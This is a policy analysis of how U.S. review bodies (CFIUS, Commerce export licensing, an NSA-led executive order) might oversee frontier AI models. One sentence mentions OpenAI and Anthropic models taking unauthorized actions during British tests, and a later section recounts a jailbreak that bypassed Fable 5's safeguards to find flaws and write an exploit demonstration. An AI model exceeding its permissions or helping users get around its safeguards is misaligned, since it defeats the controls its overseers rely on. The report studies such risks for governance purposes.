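1. **Filing.** The fund and the company can send a declaration of about five pages, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS may clear the deal or ask for a full notice. Companies that expect a difficult case often start with the notice.
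2. **Review.** Once CFIUS accepts the notice, it has 45 days to examine the deal. The intelligence director's analysis arrives during this period.
3. **Investigation.** If concerns remain, CFIUS can take another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances.
4. **Mitigation or referral.** The co-lead may offer a mitigation agreement, such as one that keeps the fund's employees away from chip designs. If no conditions would work, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president.
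5. **The president's decision.** The president has 15 days to act and must announce the decision publicly.

The members try to reach consensus. Any member that sees an unresolved security risk must recommend conditions, a suspension or a referral, and help write the analysis supporting that recommendation. Members that prefer a different course must justify it in writing. Because CFIUS does not clear a deal while a security concern is unresolved, one determined department can push a case to the president. Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel went to the president after the members failed to agree.

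The president can prohibit a deal only after finding that there is credible evidence the foreign buyer might harm national security and that other laws do not offer adequate protection. Courts cannot review those findings, but *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) gave companies a right to see the unclassified evidence against them.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS must base any restriction on three elements, which its published risk framework defines. *Threat* is a foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. *Vulnerability* is how far the American business is open to such harm. *Consequence* is the damage that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited that vulnerability.

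The case of the dating app Grindr shows how threat, vulnerability and consequence fit together. Kunlun, a Chinese gaming company, bought control of Grindr in 2016 without filing with CFIUS. CFIUS later made Kunlun sell the app, which it did in 2020. CFIUS never published its reasons, but the case is usually read as follows. The threat was that the Chinese government might force Kunlun to hand over users' data. The app was vulnerable because it held users' locations, private messages and sometimes their HIV status. The likely consequence was that Chinese spies could blackmail American officials who used it.

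A deal can raise little concern if one element of the risk is weak. A hostile government gains few ways to do harm by buying a chain of bakeries, and a close ally that buys a radar company may not want to do harm.

By law, the committee must consider whether an agreement that sets conditions is likely to work, and whether officials can verify the company's compliance and monitor and enforce the agreement. CFIUS's risk matrix, a guide for companies, lists sample conditions such as source code reviews, limits on who can access a computer system, outside monitors, and promises to keep supplying the government. Agreements made in 2025 also required companies to appoint government-approved security officers and to get permission before moving data.

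### How Congress expanded CFIUS

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988, Congress gave the president the power to block deals, but the statute did not mention the committee. It assigned investigations to "the President or the President's designee", who had 30 days to decide whether to investigate a deal and 45 days to complete the investigation (U.S. Code, 2006).

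In 2006 members of Congress learned that CFIUS had let a company owned by the government of Dubai take over terminals at several American ports. The company gave up the terminals after a public outcry. One of the bills that followed would have replaced CFIUS with a committee chaired by the secretary of homeland security, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress kept the Treasury in charge, but a 2007 law put CFIUS into statute, added the intelligence director's analysis and the lead agencies to its reviews, and required reports to Congress.

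The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* widened the committee's reach. CFIUS had previously examined deals that could give a foreigner control of a business. The act added some smaller investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land near military bases. The act also created the short declaration, made some filings mandatory and lengthened the first review from 30 days to 45.

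### What CFIUS did in 2025

| | 2025 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices filed | 207 | 2,263 |
| Investigations | 114 | 1,261 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 | 555 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 9 |

Companies also filed 140 declarations in 2025. CFIUS cleared 67% of all the year's cases within the declaration period or the first 45-day review, not counting days when the government was shut down.

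Companies withdrew 61 notices, usually after CFIUS told them their deal posed a security risk. They refiled 51 of them, which restarted the review period and gave both sides more time to negotiate. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, thinks the long government shutdown in late 2025 probably added to the number of refilings.

Three of the other ten deals ended for commercial reasons. The remaining seven ended in private over security objections, because CFIUS had found no conditions that would remove the danger or the companies had rejected the ones it offered. President Trump prohibited only two of the deals filed that year. A company gains little by waiting for a public refusal that may embarrass it.

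CFIUS imposed conditions in connection with 25 notices, or 12%. These included 15 deals that it cleared after the companies signed mitigation agreements. Most of the rest involved temporary protections or abandoned deals. The rate was the same as in 2024, but Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) noted that more companies had abandoned deals, and that presidents had made four decisions in two years, compared with five in the eight years before that.

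### What the committee form does well

Agencies that sit on a committee discover their disagreements earlier than they would if one sent finished advice to another. A Commerce official who knows the chip industry can tell the Pentagon that a supposedly unique technology is on sale in three other countries, and the Pentagon can explain why the American version matters anyway. Both have to deal with the objection before the case reaches the president.

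The economic departments have seats on CFIUS, but their arguments are limited because the committee may consider only a deal's effects on national security. The Treasury can say that a risk is small or that conditions would remove it, but it cannot argue that a thousand new jobs outweigh a real danger. The FCC's public-interest test does allow that argument, at least in principle.

Confidentiality is another advantage. CFIUS normally cannot reveal what companies tell it, or even that they have filed, so companies can show CFIUS unannounced plans and secret technology. They are willing to do so because CFIUS will not reopen a deal it has cleared unless the companies lied, left out something important or seriously broke their agreement. A company that never files can face a review years later, as Kunlun did.

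Officials can attach conditions to a useful investment instead of either blocking it or doing nothing. The 15 deals cleared in 2025 with agreements on conditions might otherwise have failed, but outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the agreements or the dangers that led to them.

### Unpublished reasons, wider scope and monitoring

Secrecy also makes CFIUS's decisions hard for companies to predict. When CFIUS clears a deal or persuades a buyer to abandon one, it publishes no opinion that later buyers could learn from, and its annual report gives only totals and general examples. The Treasury has begun to offer more guidance, and Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS Modernization* (July 2026) describes a new consultation before filing and an internal "shot clock" to speed up cases. Neither gives the public CFIUS's reasons for treating two similar deals differently.

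The committee's reach has also kept growing. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang 2023) describes how such reviews have spread to more deals and more countries. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Kilcrease (2023) recommended giving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, a stronger role as a check on CFIUS. She also urged Congress to pass general data privacy and security laws so that CFIUS would not have to address those problems one deal at a time.

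CFIUS's caseload has not always grown with its powers. Notices and declarations together fell from 440 in 2022 to 347 in 2025. Because most filings are voluntary, CFIUS staff also use databases, news reports and tips to find deals that nobody filed. They found thousands of possible cases in 2025, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

Monitoring is the ongoing expense of CFIUS review. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits that year. If each visit covered one agreement, officials would reach every company about once every six years. They also rely on company reports, outside auditors and monitors, so a company pays for much of its own supervision. In February 2025, Trump told agencies to prefer specific actions that a company can finish by a set date. That would cut costs, but some risks remain for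 as long as the company is foreign-owned.

### Who has proposed a CFIUS for AI

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal licenses for the most powerful AI models. Their plan covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that were either general-purpose or meant for use in biology, chemistry, hacking or nuclear technology. Developers would notify the government before training such a model, protect it from theft and obtain a license before release. Officials could license a low-risk model for anyone to download and limit a riskier one to vetted customers.

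The senators' proposal, archived by AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), listed four options for who would issue the licenses: an interagency body modeled on CFIUS, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. The senators wanted whichever body they chose to employ AI engineers and borrow specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security. In the bill they introduced that December, they chose a new office in the Commerce Department.

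Other proposals would have committees review investments rather than AI models. The *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act* (2023), which the U.S. Congress never passed, would have created a committee to review American investments abroad in fields that included AI. Massey (2025) examined how the president could use CFIUS and related powers to control foreign access to AI models. CFIUS can already do part of this by stopping a foreign fund from buying into an AI developer. But *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) placed CFIUS review among the less promising existing powers.

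By 2026 most of the debate had moved away from committees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposed one review agency, built around CAISI, with 30 days to examine a model before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, such as a report that users could bypass a model's safeguards. Officials from other agencies would join for the most serious threats.

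The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discussed an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton wanted CAISI or independent verifiers to vet models. These plans give one body the job of testing, so nine offices don't have to negotiate over every result.

### A model filed 60 days before release

Suppose Congress created an AI committee anyway and copied CFIUS's timetable. An American developer that has trained a model unusually good at finding software flaws plans to run it on its own servers and sell access. The developer files 60 days before the launch. In 2025, CFIUS staff took about nine business days to comment on a draft and accept the final notice, so the example allows two weeks for this step.

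| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits a draft filing |
| 14 | The committee accepts the final version and starts its review |
| 44 | The intelligence director's threat analysis is due |
| 59 | The review ends |
| 60 | The developer's planned launch |
| 104 | An investigation ends, if the committee opened one |
| 119 | The president's decision is due |

A routine case would end one day before the launch, but a hard case would delay the launch by almost two months, or longer if the committee used its 15-day extension or the developer withdrew and refiled.

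Much of the CFIUS procedure carries over to reviewing AI models. The developer could show officials an unreleased model in confidence. The Commerce Department might chair the review, with Homeland Security as co-lead because CISA defends civilian networks, and CAISI might run the tests. The Director of National Intelligence could report which foreign groups are trying to steal the model or planning to misuse it. Commerce would argue that companies need the model to repair their own software, and the Defense Department might want more time to protect military systems first.

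They might agree to release the model only to vetted security firms for three months. CFIUS's rule that conditions must be verifiable would help them choose the conditions. An auditor can check that only 40 named employees can reach the weights. It is much harder to verify a promise that the model will refuse every request to write an attack, since a user may find a new way around the safeguards the next day.

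CFIUS's definition of threat would not work for domestic AI oversight. CFIUS looks for a foreign person with the intent and capability to do harm, and the president cannot block a deal without evidence about the foreign buyer. When an American company sells access to other Americans, there is no foreign buyer, and the person who misuses the model may be an American unknown to any intelligence agency. Sometimes there may be no ill-intentioned person, as when OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions during British tests. Congress would have to define threat by what the model could do, whoever was using it, which would make the technical testers more important than the intelligence director.

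Model updates would also be hard to review this way, because CFIUS clears a deal once, while a developer may change its model every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a full 119-day process would have taken up most of the time between them. The committee would soon fall behind if every update needed a new filing, but without new filings a developer could win approval for a weak model and then make it much stronger.

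Under the investment law, a foreign investor who already owns part of a company may face another review if new rights could give it control. An AI law could similarly exempt small updates from review but require a new filing when a model's score on a hacking or biology test rose by a set amount. Developers would have to run those tests on every version, and the committee would need to keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to score just below the limit.

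Filing before release would also come too late for some risks. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for months to write code and run experiments. A thief could already have copied the weights, or the model could have damaged the company's systems. The senators' 2024 plan addressed part of this problem by requiring notice and security measures before training. A committee would need similar powers over internal use, so its first decision might be about who inside the company could use the model.

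AI review would differ most from CFIUS review when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. CFIUS can leave most filings voluntary because the government can usually undo a deal afterward. It made Kunlun sell Grindr four years after the purchase, and both of Trump's orders on deals filed in 2025 required the buyer to sell. No such order could recall published weights, so the law would have to make filing mandatory for open-weight models and forbid publication until the committee had decided, even if that took the full 119 days.

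## Export licensing by the Commerce Department

While CFIUS reviews purchases proposed by foreign investors, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews products that American companies want to export. Most of these are "dual-use" products, such as advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS uses a hybrid design of licensing with an escalation ladder, in which one civilian department issues the license, other departments review the application, and disagreements move up by fixed steps to more senior officials and finally to the president.

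In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline. It bypassed the ladder and sent the company a private letter that took effect the same evening.

### From the licensing office to the president

Clinton (1995), in *Executive Order 12981*, gave the departments of Defense, State and Energy the right to review any export license application. Suppose a company in Oregon wants to sell chip-testing machines to a factory in Malaysia, and the Defense Department suspects that the factory supplies the Chinese military. The dispute could climb through these steps:

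| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the application and refer it | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Recommend approval or denial | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| First decision | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any reviewing department | 5 | 58 |
| Second decision | Advisory Committee on Export Policy (assistant secretaries), by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
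| Appeal | Any department that lost the vote | 5 | 74 |
| Third decision | Export Administration Review Board (cabinet secretaries), by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | Any department that lost the vote | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the order's limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. The president has no deadline. Time that officials spend checking that the buyer is genuine or waiting for the company to answer questions does not count toward the 90 days.

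If the Defense Department wants to block the sale, it must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. Under the order, missing the 30-day deadline counts as not objecting. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the next, which discourages appeals over small matters.

Commerce has less power over a case as it moves up. The Operating Committee's chair, a Commerce civil servant, can overrule the other three departments. At the assistant secretary level, each department has one vote, so the other three can defeat Commerce. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, says in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that the chair's original decision stands if the vote is tied. In a few fields, including emerging technologies since 2018, the Operating Committee itself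 decides by vote. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff may attend at every level but cannot vote.

Departments must therefore explain their positions to each other, but they tell outsiders little. An exporter can present its case in person at an open session, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*. Kim wrote that the company later learns the result but not the details behind it.

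### Voting on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies and organizations that need a license to receive certain American products. A committee from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

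When four departments vote, three can add a company to the list over the fourth's objection, and any one department can then block its removal. A department that loses either vote can appeal through the same levels, up to the president. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reverses the rule for "validated end-users", foreign buyers that it trusts to receive certain goods without individual licenses. Its *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status and a majority vote to revoke it.

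Both rules make it easier to restrict trade than to allow it. That makes sense if a mistaken sale does more lasting harm than a lost one, but a company that has fixed the original problem may stay on the list because one department is still suspicious.

### Slower licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days. BIS pointed out that 62 days was well within the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown had slowed its work. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the shutdown.

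In a survey for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some companies reported export license applications that had been pending for one to two years. Only 30% believed that BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export control agencies.

Kim wrote in 2021 that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, that 5% to 10% of the committee's decisions went on to the assistant secretaries, and that cases rarely reached the cabinet board. At those rates, about 300 of the 2025 applications would have gone to the Operating Committee and 15 to 30 to the assistant secretaries.

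The true numbers may be quite different, because it is unclear how well the ladder of committees still works. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce whether the two lower committees were still meeting regularly. She cited reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was holding up applications to review them himself.

The appeals process does little to reduce that kind of delay because it settles disputes between departments, and a department has nothing to appeal until Commerce makes a decision. A cabinet secretary can ask for a stalled case to go to the board, but may not care enough about an exporter's sale to do so.

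### "Is informed" letters

The ladder starts with an application, so a company must first know that it needs a license. It can usually look this up in published rules, but BIS can also tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it needs a license for a particular product or customer. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to propose a rule or invite public comments first, as Lawfare explains.

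Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received some in 2025. Speed and secrecy help because a public proposal would give a Chinese buyer months to stock up.

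### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk that February, in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

Officials also distrusted the way Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The paper also cites the *Washington Post* as reporting that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

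Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House asked the NSA to help check the finding. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA replied that the model's guardrails could be removed.

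The two sides describe the next day differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had tried to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw it, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

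At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, under the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as sending it to that person's home country.

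Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### What changed before July 1

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption included foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the public regained access the next day.

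By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

It is unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable 5 find several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker one, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The NSA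 may have known of a worse attack, but the government has not published its evidence.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to DW's account of a letter reported by Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The detailed terms remain secret, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, not peace treaty*.

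### Which agencies took part

Kessler told a House committee in July that Commerce's "is informed" letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that Defense, State and Energy must review license applications but don't have to approve such letters.

Other parts of the government were still heavily involved. Bessent and Cairncross dealt with Anthropic, the NSA assessed the jailbreak, and CAISI tested the fix. When a representative asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was CAISI's job. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it followed the government's evaluation of the risks.

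The Defense Department had some influence through the NSA, without using its formal right of review. The State and Energy Departments have no known role. Energy's absence matters less for a hacking risk than it would for a nuclear one. But the State Department might have warned that the order would cut off allied governments and companies that were using the models to repair their software.

Export law has slower, more collective ways to do something similar. The committee that manages the Entity List can decide to inform a company individually, and a deputy assistant secretary then signs the letter. For emerging technologies, the export statute describes a process of interagency review and public notice. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process.

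The restrictions also ended outside the interagency appeals process. Lutnick removed the license requirement instead of deciding whether to grant Anthropic a license, so other departments had no decision to vote on or appeal.

### The defense of the June order

Lutnick had no AI law to invoke, so he used Commerce's broad power over exports and cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

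A model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws would interest those services. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also worried that Chinese developers might copy the model through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers.

Interagency review would have been too slow for this. The reviewing departments' first recommendations are not due until day 39, whereas Lutnick acted the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the problem. If the NSA was right about the jailbreak, attackers could keep using the model for as long as discussions continued.

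### Objections to using export law

An export normally involves sending something, but when a person uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives an answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

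Commerce could argue that distillation lets a user copy much of the model's ability without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

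The military-intelligence provision also fits awkwardly. It concerns certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets. A customer with employees in Canada sued, though courts have limited power to review export controls.

Even people who want the government to control dangerous models objected to how it chose this one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. Other developers couldn't tell whether their models would have passed. Suspicion also grew that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this, but without a published test, outsiders had no standard to check his denial against.

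Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily people can find them. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work. Commerce might have disagreed, but with a public scale, the two sides would have had to say which points they disagreed on.

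Customers had no warning. Those who had built Fable 5 into their products lost it within a day of the first official demand, and defenders lost Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws before attackers did. Customers still faced uncertainty after July 1, because Lutnick can reimpose the controls for breaches of terms that they cannot read. In September, Mike Allen asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Lutnick said that he trusted Anthropic and added, "They've done what we asked," which would tell a competitor little about how to follow the same rules.

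### Does a trade ministry favor sales?

Commerce is supposed to help American companies sell abroad, so critics have long suspected it of approving exports that the Pentagon would refuse. Kim, a former chair of the Operating Committee, disagreed, writing that Commerce voted to deny any sale that would clearly harm national security, whatever the cost to business. Kim wrote that the chair overruled the Pentagon only when the facts or the rules did not support a denial. Few outsiders can examine the decisions Kim was defending.

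Recent decisions have both tightened and loosened controls on AI chips and Chinese companies. In 2025 BIS restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, but within months the administration agreed to license H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue. BIS also extended its restrictions that year to companies at least half owned by those on the Entity List, but in November it suspended the rule for a year during a trade truce with China. In July 2026 BIS gave G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, license-free access to advanced chips, despite concern that the technology might reach China. Warren cited a report that officials had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks to the Entity List. BIS has made no additions to the list since October 2025.

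Other evidence does not fit a simple bias toward sales. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, an average of about 130 a quarter over four years. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16. Chipmakers waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to sell even to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

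The looser decisions look more like White House diplomacy than favors from Commerce to exporters. Moving licensing to the Defense Department would not prevent them, since its secretary also answers to the president. The escalation process offers some protection, because a department that thinks Commerce is being too permissive can object in writing and have more senior officials decide. But Commerce can issue or withdraw an "is informed" letter without giving other departments that chance.

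Commerce did not favor sales when it shut down one of the country's best-known AI products. The greater risk with AI may be that a secretary who negotiates trade deals starts to treat access to a model as a bargaining chip.

### From an emergency letter to a reviewed license

The ordinary licensing process, as it stands, could not handle a public chatbot. Lutnick demanded an "individually validated" license, which suits a shipment of machines to a named factory, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users. A workable license would have to cover a version of a model and a class of users, such as everyone who receives that version with a particular set of safeguards.

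Commerce could keep its emergency power and still bring in the other departments. An "is informed" letter about an AI model might lapse after two weeks unless Defense, State and Energy had reviewed the evidence and a majority voted to extend it. The deadlines would need to be much shorter than the ladder's, because the whole Fable 5 dispute lasted 18 days, less than half the time the departments normally have before their first recommendations are due. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical abilities worry them, BIS could publish those abilities in a holding category it already uses for newly controlled technology. Developers would then know the threshold before they released a model.

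Neither change would solve the problem that export law restricts only foreigners' access. Lutnick's letter kept Fable 5 from American criminals because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A company that had verified its users' nationalities could have obeyed the same letter by blocking a Canadian accountant while still serving an American hacker.

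## NSA-led review of AI models under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. The order puts the NSA in charge of the main judgment about such models, though it must consult civilian bodies first. This reverses the usual hybrid design, used at the FCC, in which a civilian regulator decides after security agencies advise it.

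Under the June 2 order, a model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it is found to be sufficiently good at hacking. The government wants to examine these models before outsiders can use them, but the label itself does not prohibit anything.

### Who does what

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work like this:

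| Task | Who acts | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the hacking tests and the review process | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
| Make the finding | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department |
| Examine covered models | "The Federal Government" | Nobody named |
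| Choose trusted partners | Developers, together with "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |

Commerce has a say in how the review is designed but not in its finding. The NSA's director may ask CAISI, Commerce's testing center, for its opinion but doesn't have to.

The hacking tests are a classified benchmark that most developers' staff will never see. Officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

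The order is not entirely clear about what the NSA's director decides. Under one sentence, the agencies must "determine the threshold" at which a model is covered, and under the next, the director makes "such a determination". On a narrow reading, the director sets the threshold and someone else could compare each model with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* both take the broader view that the director also decides whether each model is covered.

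A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", so the public may wait more than 30 days. The order sets no consequence if officials find something alarming.

Trusted partners are organizations that get a model early, mainly so they can repair their own systems before attackers have similar tools. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate.

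Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave up little by including this because, as J. Benton Heath explained in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The disclaimer also applies only to section 3, so it did not stop Commerce from using its separate export powers against Anthropic.

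### The May draft

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April but withheld it from the public. By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug".

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order that month but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) compares the two texts. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, the same length as a full CFIUS review and investigation. The final order cut this to 30 days and added the disclaimer about licensing. Both versions made the review voluntary.

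Thirty days is enough for a substantial set of tests. CAISI finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out. But testers who find a serious flaw on day 25 have little time to check whether the developer has fixed it.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The agencies were still designing the review when the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model. On June 26, two weeks after Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said that it had shown officials the model's abilities and its launch plans, that they had requested a limited preview, and that it had told them who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

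Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as organizations the government had vetted, which would give the government a larger role than OpenAI described. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The public release followed that month.

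Approval came after only 12 days, but outsiders could not tell what had changed. The tests may have found a fault that OpenAI fixed, or officials may have just wanted more time for their review. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited release, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

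Anthropic and OpenAI had each picked their own early partners for cybersecurity work, through programs called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to a reprint titled *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

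Both statements could be true, since choosing a model's first users is different from approving its public release. But whoever chooses the first users decides which companies can fix their software first, and perhaps which get a head start on their competitors. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagined the administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the government has published no criteria that would rule it out.

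### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished their framework by the deadline at the start of August, and the White House kept it private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented the final version to a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials did not let anyone photograph or scan it, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

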